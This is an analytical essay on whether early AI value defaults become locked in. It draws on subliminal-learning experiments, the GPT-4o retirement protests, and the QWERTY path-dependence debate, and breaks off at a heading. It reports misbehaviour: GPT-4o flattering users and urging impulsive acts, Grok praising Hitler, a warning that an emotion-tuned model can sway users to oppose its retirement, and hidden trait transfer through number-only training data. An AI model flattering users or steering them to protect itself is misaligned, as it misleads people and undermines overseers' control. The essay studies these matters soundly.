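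Nief, Fu and colleagues, however, argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that subliminal learning depends on training with LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small added component, whose capacity is set by its rank. The effect was strong only at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the weights. It also depended on the instructions the student had seen. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf 50% of the time under its usual instructions, 20% when the instructions called it ChatGPT, and 13% when it had no instructions. A model not trained on the numbers named the wolf 9% of the time.

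Van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA, so their replication doesn't answer this objection. Cloud and colleagues trained their GPT models through an OpenAI service whose method is not public, so those results don't settle it either.

Even if subliminal learning is real, its effects fade over successive models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows a trait through ten generations, each trained on output from the one before. After a large initial drop, the trait's effect on behaviour shrank by about 14% per generation up to the fifth and by about 7% after that. By the tenth, a little under 40% of the first generation's effect remained. The trait's internal trace faded more slowly still. Extending the fitted curve would leave it at 51% of the teacher's level after thirty generations and 45% after a hundred. The paper notes that three selected chains of ten generations can't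 show whether the trace would eventually vanish or level off. They therefore can't show whether a value feedback loop would carry the trait forward temporarily or permanently.

### Do moral and political leanings pass too?

Some experiments have studied traits closer to values than names, favourite phrases or a love of owls. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers first trained teacher models on opinion data to give them preferences concerning demographic groups. The teachers then labelled ordinary task data with no opinion questions. Student models trained on those labels consistently acquired their teachers' preferences, most strongly from teachers trained on opinions grouped by religion. The strength of the effect also depended on the student and the task.

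*Imprinting* (2026) makes an even cleaner comparison. Three teachers, one ordinary, one trained to accept harm and one trained to avoid it, answered the same science and mathematics questions, drawn from a pool of 16,364. The researchers kept only correct answers, gave every student the same questions and included no harmful requests or refusals in the data. The teacher's attitude to harm could still shift the student's behaviour. The questions can't have caused the difference, because only the teacher varied.

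Political preferences can also pass from one model to another through training data made up only of numbers. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, a Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump mentioned Trump in about 78% of replies when asked for its favourite politician, compared with about 0.06% for a student of an ordinary teacher. Qwen refused to answer 20–25% of such questions before this training and refused less often afterwards, so the student also lost part of an existing default. Preferences for politicians passed more strongly than preferences for animals. However, naming a favourite politician is very different from holding a position on pensions or care for the old.

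All these experiments gave the teacher an artificial leaning, usually a strong one, and none of them tested whether ChatGPT's own views spread to another company's model. Similar views in two finished models wouldn't prove that one inherited them from the other, because companies that train on much the same web pages and hire raters with similar views could arrive at similar leanings independently. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) cites early research that described ChatGPT as pro-environmental and left-libertarian, as well as research that traces political bias from pretraining text through to the finished model.

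ChatGPT's early answers to political questions were hedged and balanced. This is also a value default, and perhaps the one most likely to have spread to other models. If it did spread, it may have weakened the feedback loop between people and AI, because when users' opinions shift, an even-handed model passes on little of that shift. It would influence what people regard as normal by suggesting that most questions have two respectable answers.

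### Path dependence, common causes or imitation?

Other models seem to simply imitate the wording of whichever company leads the market. In 2023, developers copied ChatGPT, and models called themselves ChatGPT. By 2026, Kimi's wording and tool use were closer to Claude's than to GPT-5's, and GLM could readily imitate Claude. If developers switch to copying each new leader, the first leader's habits will last only where the next leader shares them.

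Companies have also worked to make their models distinct. Anthropic wrote a constitution describing Claude's values and character. According to Marks and colleagues, this was partly to create a type of AI that didn't exist in earlier text. In the customer service tests, Claude and Kimi answered with exclamations such as "Excellent!" and "Perfect!", while GPT-5 was brief and procedural. OpenAI's own models no longer sound like the ChatGPT of 2022, so it is hard to argue that its early style locked in the rest of the industry.

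Other features survived the change of leader. Most popular models still present themselves as a single, polite AI assistant that answers questions in turn, and most still refuse some requests. These features could be lasting effects of early choices, but they are also the ones for which common causes are most plausible, since companies sell to similar customers and base models already contain the character of a helpful professional. We can't separate the two explanations using the history of one industry, just as we can't tell from one Music Lab world whether the leading song was the best or the luckiest.

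To help answer this question, a company could train a base model only on text from before November 2022, and have people who had never used a chatbot write the example answers and rate the results. It could then repeat the process with ChatGPT's early answers as the examples. If both models ended up with much the same manner and values, common causes would be the better explanation. If they differed, that would show that ChatGPT's defaults can influence other models, and further rounds of retraining would show whether the influence fades.

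Until someone tries this, the spread of ChatGPT's defaults is good evidence that models pass habits to one another but only weak evidence of path dependence in values. The case is strongest for questions that companies rarely train on directly, where a model may still fall back on training text about how AI assistants behave.

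## What keeps an early default in place?

Copying can pass a default from one model to the next, but a company that dislikes the default can try to train it away. A default therefore lasts only if changing it costs too much or people come to want it. Economists use increasing returns to explain similar persistence in technology.

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, takes four sources of increasing returns from Arthur and argues that political institutions share them: set-up costs, learning, coordination and self-fulfilling expectations. In *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, James Tillman describes four kinds of inertia in AI models: direct, institutional, user-and-developer and norm-setting. Inertia can protect a default however few people use it, but it can't by itself turn a small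 early lead into a large one. That requires the default's advantage to grow as more people adopt it.

### What a company has invested

A company that wanted its model to suggest family care first, instead of presenting family care and paid care equally, would have to persuade its lawyers, researchers and managers, write new training examples and test the result. Forethought's essay calls the reluctance to do this institutional inertia. It adds that a company has seen how its present specification works in billions of conversations, so any large change brings unfamiliar risks.

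Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, illustrates such risks. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, Grok's account on the social network X began praising Hitler in July 2025. xAI blamed an unauthorised update, which added instructions not to worry about offending "politically correct" people.

Reaching agreement inside a company takes about the same effort however many people use its model, but knowledge of the model's failures grows with use, which gives the company with the most users a growing advantage. Still, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic treats its specification as permanent. OpenAI writes its specification for models up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects to make important changes to its own.

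Direct inertia, the transmission of behaviour through training data, matches none of Arthur's four sources because it does not require anyone to prefer the old behaviour. It is closer to a Pólya urn, in which earlier draws change the odds of later ones without giving anyone a reason to choose a colour.

### What users and developers have learned

People get better at using a particular model. *Differentiation and personality in AI models*, an essay by someone at the publisher O'Reilly, describes moving an unfinished project from Claude to an OpenAI model, which carried on from the project's files without trouble. But a set of instructions the author had developed with Claude worked less well for colleagues, who lacked the author's history with it. The essay calls this accumulated context a form of lock-in.

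Developers face a similar burden with prompts, the instructions they write for a model. *AI Assurance* (2026) calls a prompt a "behavioural specification" that developers must test again whenever the model changes. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites research in which prompts lost substantial accuracy on a different model until someone rewrote them.

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT, 2025) expects habits like these to spread through organisations, where routines built around one tool make it harder to adopt others that are at least as good. Outside organisations, a user's skill with Claude mostly benefits that user, and newcomers arrive without habits. A default that rests only on individual habit will therefore fade as its users leave.

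### Software that expects refusals

Coordination gives a default an advantage that grows with adoption. Suppose a charity builds an advice service for carers on a model that refuses to say how much of a sedative would kill a frail patient. The charity relies on that refusal instead of building its own filter. If the model's developer dropped the refusal, the charity and thousands of other customers would have to add filters. A rival company that wanted their business would also have a reason to make its model refuse. Forethought's essay compares customers' expectations of how models behave to technical standards such as the codes that web servers send to browsers, which have lasted because so much software depends on them.

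This mechanism is strong for refusals but weak for most contested values. For example, hardly any software would stop working if a chatbot mentioned care homes before spare bedrooms.

### Expecting a default to last

Expectations can be self-fulfilling when people try to choose the option they think will prevail. If developers expect models to keep refusing certain requests, they build software that relies on those refusals, which gives AI companies a reason to keep them.

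Public expectations can also keep an early default in place, which the essay calls norm-setting inertia. Its example is political impartiality. If people know that the main models don't favour any party or company, a model that began praising the government would look like an abuse of power, and users might protest or leave. Without that precedent, few people might notice the change.

Nobody seems to have measured how strong any of these sources is for AI values. The table suggests how a researcher could do so.

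| Source of increasing returns | Closest kind of inertia | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up costs | Institutional | Staff time and money that a company spends on changing one default, compared across companies of different sizes |
| Learning | User-and-developer | Time that people need to regain their old performance after researchers move them to another model at random |
| Coordination | User-and-developer | Number of applications that need repair when a model stops refusing a type of request, at different market shares |
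| Self-fulfilling expectations | Norm-setting | Change in what developers build, or users demand, after learning that a default will soon end |

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o is the best-documented case of users resisting a change of model. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) calculates that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any other model except possibly the original, which Wu leaves out. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested online, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users.

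Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many users also objected to losing the choice of model. Attachment may differ between countries, since *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found language of attachment in 78% of Japanese posts and 38% of English ones.

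The protest lasted for months. Wu collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that posting peaked around the final retirement in February, not the first withdrawal. But both researchers searched for a hashtag that only people who cared about GPT-4o were likely to use, so their figures don't measure how common the attachment was.

OpenAI (2026) reported in January that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February. The figure understates attachment among the paying users who had a choice. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. Even so, most people had moved to the new default within six months. Some supporters were still asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights in October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese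 technology outlet 量子位. Developers will lose access to GPT-4o in January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

The protest did affect later models. OpenAI said that users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the company then retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, a month after GPT-4o. A trait can outlast the model that made it popular, because a company can build it into each successor.

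The case is weaker evidence about moral or political values. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, Wu found that 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 31% mentioned the model's manner or the quality of its answers. Users wanted a particular companion and seldom mentioned its position on a contested question. But attachment could protect values too. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its retirement. If such a model also leaned towards one view of family duty, its most loyal users would be defending that leaning too.

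### Handing work to AI

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* adapts Arthur's equation to people who hand work to AI without checking it. In Arthur's 1983 paper, an option is worth

*U* = *a* + *rn*

to someone who naturally values it at *a*, when *n* people have already adopted it and each adds *r*. The delegation model replaces the fixed value *a* with quality per unit of effort:

*U* = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

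Here *C* is the effort a way of working takes, and *P*(*n*) is the quality of the results. With delegation, *P*(*n*) may rise at first but falls once *n* passes some threshold, because undetected errors spread and people lose the skill to judge the work.

In a hypothetical example, a hundred social workers advise families about care. Each either checks a chatbot's draft before sending it or delegates by sending it unchanged. Checking gives a quality of 12 for 1.5 units of effort, and delegating gives 8 for 1 unit, so both give 8 per unit. Each colleague who works the same way adds 0.04, because they can share templates and deadlines. Once more than 40 delegate, each further delegator lowers the quality of the unchecked drafts by 0.05.

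Each social worker gets 12 if everyone checks and 9 if everyone delegates. Both outcomes are equilibria. When everyone delegates, a worker who went back to checking alone would get only about 8. If more than about 67 people delegate, the group moves towards universal delegation, and if fewer do, it moves towards universal checking. The boundary would be 50 if quality did not fall as more people delegated. If quality fell twice as fast, by 0.1 per delegator, delegation would never be the better choice and the group would always return to checking.

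The numbers are invented because the paper gives no estimates. It also describes delegation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by delegating no matter what the others do, so there is only one equilibrium. Path dependence therefore requires the benefit of working like one's colleagues to be large enough to create a second equilibrium. Other outcomes the paper considers include a stable mixture in which a minority keeps checking, and a case where institutions require people to verify and document their work.

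In this model, a habit of work becomes fixed, not a view about parents. But the habit could strengthen a value feedback loop, because when social workers pass on drafts unchanged, the AI's default reaches more families and more of the text that later AI models learn from.

### Forces that weaken a default

*AI Assurance* says that providers retire a model version within 12 to 18 months of its release, and *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a forced change roughly every 12 months. Developers can't put off the change, because an application that depends on a retired model stops working on the shutdown date. Since developers have to retest their prompts anyway, a provider that changes a default at the same time adds less to their costs than one that changes it between releases. The provider can also give the new model the old default.

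Competition can keep several defaults in use. *Differentiation and personality in AI models* contrasts ChatGPT's caution with Claude's written constitution and Grok's rebelliousness. When early testers found Grok's politics close to ChatGPT's, Musk promised to shift them, and Grok's answers then changed to match his posts. If people choose models that already suit their views, competition may also preserve the divisions between them. A country could then keep a 60–40 split on filial duty because each side uses a different assistant.

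Personalisation replaces the company's default with the user's own choice. ChatGPT users can select a friendly tone or adjust its warmth, though many will leave the settings alone. Remembering a user's past conversations makes the company's original default less important for that user, but it also makes leaving the company harder.

New uses have no established default. Forethought's essay calls these "wet cement" moments, and its main example is how a model should treat people other than its user. When Claude ran a vending machine, it sometimes gave customers very generous deals and sometimes bargained hard. Similarly, an assistant phoning care homes for a family would have to decide whether to mention that the mother wanders at night, if the home might then turn her down. Few people have settled expectations about this, so the first widely used assistants could have more influence on it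 than on the much older question of who should look after her.

### Company behaviour and public values

Internal agreement, training methods, the need to retest prompts and software that relies on refusals can all lead companies to keep a default for years. During that time, the default may pull public opinion towards it, but these pressures don't make the public's values self-sustaining. Opinion moves again when the company changes its specification, as in the model by Tomašev and colleagues in which developers write fixed values into every assistant. For one society to have several value equilibria, a view must become easier to hold as more people hold it.

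Norm-setting could keep an early default in place, because people who have come to expect the default answer may object when a company changes it. Delegation could add to this effect by leaving people less able to judge the answers. The effect may be strongest, though, in institutions unrelated to AI. Pierson, following the economic historian Douglass North, argues that institutions reinforce one another and that people adapt to them. In a country where most people think children should care for their parents, governments may build few care homes and employers may offer long family leave. A daughter who holds the limited-duty view would then find few affordable places for her mother, and might come to think that looking after her at home is simply what people do.

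In such a country, an AI default would need to last only long enough to move opinion across the boundary between two equilibria. The country's own institutions would then keep opinion there even if the company retired the model. Everyday use of a chatbot seems to shift opinion so little that a default is likely to do this only where opinion is already close to the boundary.

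## Was QWERTY a mistake that could have been avoided?

A self-sustaining choice may still be a good one, and if it is bad, people may have had no way to avoid it. Economists have argued about this mostly through one example, the QWERTY keyboard.

### How David told the story

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) asked why computers still used an early typewriter layout. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. In his machine, each key swung a metal bar up against the underside of the paper, where the typist couldn't see what it printed. Bars struck in quick succession tended to jam, and the machine then printed the same letter repeatedly until the typist raised the carriage to look. Sholes began with an alphabetical keyboard and spent six years rearranging it to reduce the jams. In 1873, the arms maker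 Remington took over production, and its mechanics made the last changes within months.

QWERTY's early lead was small. A typewriter cost $125, the business was close to bankruptcy in 1878, and David estimates that the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Inventors also found ways to avoid jams, such as putting the letters on a revolving sleeve. Two successful machines without typebars, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with the "Ideal" keyboard, with DHIATENSOR as its home row. Those ten letters can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

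David's explanation is touch typing, or typing from memory without looking at the keys. It appeared in the late 1880s, and its inventors designed it for Remington's keyboard. He blames three features of the system that grew up around it:

- **Technical interrelatedness.** A typewriter was worth more to an employer if typists knew its layout, and a typist's skill was worth more if employers owned matching machines.
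- **Economies of scale.** The more people used one layout, the cheaper it became for everyone, because typists, employers and typing schools could find each other more easily.
- **Investment that is hard to reverse.** Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, while manufacturers could change theirs cheaply. The machines therefore adapted to the typists.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) quotes an 1872 letter from James Densmore, Sholes's partner, who was trying out a new layout. Densmore wrote that he was already getting quite familiar with it by the end of his second letter. If he was typical, typists could switch keyboards with very little effort before touch typing, which suggests that touch typing made switching much harder.

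David compared typists' successive choices of layout to draws from a generalised Pólya urn, and concluded that competition had pushed the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His evidence came mainly from a rival layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1936. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists on this layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

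### How much faster was Dvorak's keyboard?

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout. The Navy study reported a gain in output of about 74%, according to the Library of Congress (2023). But Galbraith and Kay point out that Dvorak, then a naval officer, ran the study and wrote the report. He also stood to earn licence fees if people adopted his keyboard.

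In the 1950s, the General Services Administration, which manages purchasing for the US government, commissioned the researcher Earle Strong to test the Dvorak keyboard. According to the web page *Dvorak keyboard layout*, Strong retrained a group of QWERTY typists on Dvorak, and they needed 100 hours to regain their old speed. He then gave them further training, while a second group of equal ability had extra training on QWERTY. The Dvorak group was less accurate in both one-minute and five-minute tests. In his 1956 report, Strong advised the government not to switch to Dvorak.

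The evidence is thin on both sides. Strong tested only 20 typists, all of whom already knew QWERTY, so his results don't show how beginners would do. Time reported that children at a University of Chicago school learned to type twice as fast on Dvorak's keyboard, but the claim came from the school's own teachers.

Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, notes that three ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis found Dvorak's layout faster by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Liebowitz and Margolis saw no clear advantage in these figures. Kay replies that an advantage of that size would normally beat a rival in a competitive market, so something must have held Dvorak's keyboard back.

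The time lost to retraining could explain this. If a typist loses 100 hours of work and then types 5% faster, she needs 2,000 hours of typing to make up the loss. At four hours a day, this takes about two years, not ten days. Few employers would pay for the training when the typist could leave for another job before then. A beginner would gain from the start, but only if employers owned Dvorak machines. According to Time, most typewriter manufacturers offered them but had sold only 1,000.

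Liebowitz and Margolis also objected that David's model of the market has little or no role for entrepreneurs, and no guarantees, rentals or advertising, as quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). Manufacturers did compete, and typists took part in speed contests in which experts reached 80 to 90 words a minute. A much faster layout might have shown its advantage there, but the best-trained contestants had probably learned QWERTY, since touch typing had developed alongside it. Galbraith and Kay report that observers also thought the machine's mechanics, not the layout, were the main limit on a touch typist's speed.

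### Three degrees of path dependence

Even if QWERTY was slower, someone would still have to show that people could have avoided it. In 1995, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, divided path dependence into three degrees, according to whether an early choice was an error and whether the error was avoidable:

- **First-degree path dependence.** An early choice has lasting effects and would be costly to reverse, but it involves no inefficiency. Someone who parts his hair on the left on a whim may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
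- **Second-degree path dependence.** A choice turns out to be worse than an alternative and is costly to change, but nobody could have known this when they made it. Suppose people bought VHS video recorders instead of the rival Beta format, and Beta later proved capable of much better pictures.
- **Third-degree path dependence.** A choice leads to a worse outcome although a feasible way of recognising and reaching a better one exists, or existed in the past. Suppose most buyers preferred Beta from the start, but none of them knew that the others did too, so a small early lead for VHS grew until it took the market.

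These video examples are hypothetical. Liebowitz and Margolis think only the third degree is a real failure. In standard economic theory, people do the best they can with what they know, so they will sometimes regret a choice that was sensible at the time. The theory has a problem only if people know of a better path, could take it at a reasonable cost, and still don't.

Liebowitz and Margolis draw on the economist Oliver Williamson's idea of remediability. A bad outcome is remediable if there is or was a feasible arrangement that would be better, even after counting the costs of reaching it. On this view, a critic who claims that a market has failed has to describe a specific policy whose benefits would exceed its costs, including the cost of administering it. Comparing the market with an ideal one isn't enough. They say that this standard shifts the burden of proof to the critic without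 assuming that the world is already as good as it could be.

By this classification, David's claim about the Navy study is third-degree, because if retraining really paid for itself in ten days, people were passing up a large and obvious gain. His claim that one event led to another in the history of typewriters requires only first-degree path dependence.

### Why avoidable errors might be rare

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that anyone who knows of a better path can usually profit by leading others onto it. In the earlier contest, everyone chooses A because it is worth 10 at first and B only 8, though B improves faster with use. If someone owned B, they could pay the first four adopters 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 units to choose it, and B would then be at least as good as A for everyone who followed. The owner would spend 5 units to start a technology that creates 1,780 more units of value than A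 over its first 100 adopters, and could recover the money by charging the later ones.

Arthur's model has no owners, so nobody makes this investment. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that a lasting error also requires an odd distribution of knowledge. Someone must know B is better but fail to profit from it, while the adopters know little beyond their own immediate payoffs.

They support the argument with the history of video recorders, which Arthur had offered as an example of increasing returns. Buyers abandoned the early leader, Sony's Beta, for a product they liked better. Sony launched Beta in 1975 and had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years, but its small cassette at first held only an hour of tape. The larger VHS cassette held more, and in 1977 the American company RCA began selling a VHS machine that could record for four hours. VHS was outselling Beta within months,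 and by more than two to one by mid-1979. Beta's reputation for better pictures seems undeserved. In four reviews, the magazine *Consumer Reports* preferred VHS pictures twice and Beta's once, and found no difference in the other.

Dvorak's keyboard also had owners, Dvorak and Dealey, who held the patent and promoted it energetically. Their failure may mean that the improvement was too small to cover the cost of switching, or that two inventors couldn't afford to subsidise typists, schools and employers all at once, as a company like RCA might have done.

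### David's reply

David replied that his critics had turned a claim about how history works into one about market failure. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) defines path dependence much as Page does, by history's effect on the long-run distribution of outcomes, not by whether the outcomes are good or bad. David wrote that he had wanted to bring history into economics and was surprised that people read his work as an attack on free markets.

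David made an earlier version of the argument in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, which maintains that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. History may decide whether a country drives on the left or the right, but either works equally well. Conversely, when a factory pollutes a river because it doesn't pay for the damage, the pollution is a market failure even if it would have happened regardless of earlier events. David also cites a result from economic theory that when people trade before prices have settled, the order of the trades can determine which of many efficient outcomes the market reaches, even if it always ends efficiently.

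He objected that the three degrees do not even separate path-dependent processes from others, which seems right. Formally, Liebowitz and Margolis require only that an action affect the choices available at some later time, and they accept that any economy with durable goods meets this condition. A factory that keeps an old machine until it wears out would count, even if keeping it causes only a lag and makes no difference in the long run.

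But Liebowitz and Margolis did not invent the claim about market failure. David's 1985 paper called QWERTY "the wrong system" and blamed decentralised decisions for keeping it in place. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they called the idea that people get stuck with choices that are no longer appropriate "the juicy version of the theory", because it implies that markets can't be trusted. In *Paul David on Path Dependence* (2007), the economist Peter Klein thought David's later answer to his critics was surprisingly weak. David's definition of path dependence holds up, but his answer gives no new evidence that Dvorak's keyboard was better.

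### Can anything qualify as an avoidable error?

David's other main objection is that hardly anything could meet the definition of third-degree path dependence. If everyone knew they would gain from a change, even after paying all the costs of organising it, rational people would already have made it. He wrote that such cases would be "as scarce as hens' teeth". If people didn't change because organising it was too expensive, Liebowitz and Margolis would count that expense as a real cost and conclude that no feasible alternative existed. Almost any good explanation of why an inferior standard survives would therefore disqualify it as third-degree path dependence.

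Liebowitz and Margolis allow that the definition could cover a case in which everyone would gain by switching together but each person prefers the old standard as long as the others use it. They also allow that it could cover an opportunity people missed in the past, but they give no real example of either.

David adds that Williamson distinguished between remedies that private parties can arrange and those that need a government, a distinction Liebowitz and Margolis did not discuss. No single employer could have changed what typists learned, but a government could have, through public schools and its own offices. The US government considered such a change when it commissioned Strong's test, and rejected it because of the results.

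A bad standard can also look efficient because switching away from it is expensive. Suppose a better standard would have cost 5 units more at the start, and switching to it today would cost 100 units and bring a benefit of 80. Nobody should switch now, yet the early choice has left people 75 units worse off. David's real example is the "millennium bug", the flaw in computer programs that stored years as two digits. He put the likely cost of repairs at $300 billion. The repairs looked like a sensible investment to each company, but part of the bill came from the earlier decision to store years that way.

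Whether such an error was avoidable depends on what people knew at the time, and David's own account supports his critics on this point. He wrote that Remington's engineers never dreamed of touch-typing manuals, and he did not think they should have. On that account, the original choice of QWERTY was at worst a second-degree case. A third-degree case would have to come later, perhaps in the 1890s, when typists were learning to touch type and other keyboards were still on sale. David called the Ideal keyboard "more sensible" than QWERTY, but he cited no typing speed test to show that anyone knew it was better.

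The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not yet found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, considered the question circular because it assumes that private profit would correct any market failure. He argued that economic theory gives no reason to expect the best outcome when each user's choice affects the value of others' choices, so anyone who says the market chose well should have to show it.

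The burden of proof should depend on what someone wants to establish. Someone who wants a government to replace a standard should show that the change is worth its cost, but a historian explaining where the standard came from doesn't have to show that it is inefficient. David didn't want governments to pick winners. He thought they should try to keep options open until people know more about the consequences of committing to one.

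### Would QWERTY win again?

More recent research casts doubt on whether QWERTY was an accident. The typebars in Sholes's machine hung in a circle, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. Kay counted how often letters on neighbouring bars appeared side by side in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words from the same period. The figure for Dvorak's layout comes from Galbraith and Kay.

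| Layout on Sholes's machine | Pairs of letters on neighbouring bars | Roughly one in every |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 146 | 1,000 words |
| Dvorak | 2,358 | 60 words |
| Alphabetical | 5,599 | 26 words |

The bars that had to hang side by side carried letters that rarely occur together in English, such as X and D. Kay also calculated that the letters of "typewriter" had only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of all landing in the top letter row at random, which supports the story that Remington wanted its salesmen to type the word easily.

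In 2011, Kay thought these results confirmed David's view, and he saw QWERTY as a superb solution to a problem that no longer existed. In 2013, he published the article *Rerun the Tape of History and QWERTY Always Wins*. By 2025, he and Galbraith were arguing that QWERTY was not a case of path dependence. They credited its success to ingenious design and to the inventors' decision to keep the design principle secret.

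The evidence for this secret is indirect. Galbraith and Kay examined about 600 letters and other documents and found that they hardly mention the layout. They interpret this silence as a sign that the inventors were protecting something valuable, but the inventors might equally have thought the layout a minor detail. Smithsonian Magazine describes another theory, that the layout developed from the advice of telegraph operators who used early machines to write down Morse code.

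Whether QWERTY would win again depends on how far back history restarts. If it restarted in 1872 with Sholes's machine, a layout that kept common letter pairs apart would probably have a strong advantage. If it restarted a few years earlier, a machine without typebars might succeed first, perhaps one with a print wheel like the device Thomas Edison patented in 1872, and its makers would have no jams to avoid.

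Even for Sholes's machine, QWERTY was not the only good layout. Galbraith and Kay found that swapping V and J, for example, would also have kept common letter pairs apart. They tried ten such swaps, and none did better than QWERTY at letting typists alternate hands, which makes typing faster. But ten swaps are a tiny sample of the possible layouts.

Other countries' keyboards can't serve as independent tests of whether QWERTY was avoidable, because they were not invented independently. Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, treats the German QWERTZ and French AZERTY as adaptations of QWERTY. Galbraith and Kay mention a typewriter on the French market that had a QWERTY keyboard in 1901 and an AZERTY one by 1911, but no record explains the change.

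### Three separate claims

Path dependence, inefficiency, and avoidable inefficiency are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. For QWERTY, the evidence is strongest for path dependence, weaker for inefficiency, and weakest for the claim that the inefficiency could have been avoided.

Galbraith and Kay deny that QWERTY is even a case of path dependence. They argue that anyone can now rearrange the keys with software, and that people keep QWERTY anyway. But software removes only the cost of changing the machine, which David said was already falling in the 1890s. Typists are still used to QWERTY, and beginners still find it printed on almost every keyboard. Sholes had a good reason for his layout, which was to prevent jams, but it still counts as what David called a "historical accident", a choice that people made for reasons unrelated to its later consequences. The layout's survival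 long after the jams had gone is good evidence of path dependence, provided that another layout, such as the Ideal, could have become just as firmly established.

The case that QWERTY is inefficient is weaker. Galbraith and Kay cite a study of 168,000 volunteers by Dhakal and colleagues, in which self-taught typists who used fewer fingers were often almost as fast as trained touch typists. The largest group were slow, careful typists, who would gain little from any other layout. QWERTY may slow fast typists by a few per cent. Nobody seems to have added up the loss to all typists since the 1890s, the total that David thinks matters.

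There is no good evidence that the inefficiency was avoidable. Showing that it was would require evidence of a time when people knew of a better layout and the benefits of switching exceeded the costs. The best candidate is the 1940s, but that case rests largely on Dvorak's study of his own invention. David suggested that economists look beyond keyboards to technologies such as light-water nuclear reactors and farming that depends heavily on pesticides, where a wrong choice would matter far more than slower typing.

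## Could a bad default in AI values be noticed and replaced?

Liebowitz and Margolis would call a bad AI default a real failure only if someone knew of a better one that a company could have adopted at a reasonable cost. They would also ask why nobody who stood to gain from the better default had paid for the change. One company has published enough to answer these questions about one default.

### The flattering model

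On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

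Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests that a model had to pass measured flattery, although OpenAI's written specification discouraged it. The company released the update because of the users' reaction, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

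Keeping the old version would have been easy, and OpenAI had a reputation to protect. The error was avoidable, and therefore third-degree, if a few testers' unease counts as knowledge. Otherwise it was second-degree, the kind that people can recognise only afterwards. It lasted about five days, far too short for lock-in.

The users' ratings were part of the value feedback loop and favoured the flattering model, while the specification and the testers' judgement were partly independent of the loop. User feedback did help expose the problem after the full release, so people may have needed a few days with the model to notice what they missed when giving quick ratings.

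### The case that bad defaults correct themselves

A sceptic could treat the rollback as typical. Providers retire most models within 12 to 18 months, and each new release is a chance to change a default. Changing a default also takes less time per person than switching keyboard layouts. In the US government's test of the Dvorak layout, each typist needed 100 hours to regain their old speed. If a company spent 10,000 hours of staff time on changing a default, that would be less than a tenth of a second for each of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. Some users and developers would also have to adjust their habits and prompts, but few would need 100 hours.

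An AI company also owns its default, so it could pay for a better one now and profit later from the users that default attracts, as the owner of a better technology could. If the company didn't do this, a rival could offer a better default.

Some economists who take lock-in seriously doubt that it is permanent. *Innovation and Lock-in* (Cantner and Vannuccini, 2016) models a market in which the leading option gains share because it is ahead, while improvements to each option become harder to find. In this model, a market heading towards a single winner can reverse under some conditions. New competitors make lock-in even less likely, and AI has had many.

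### What a rollback does not undo

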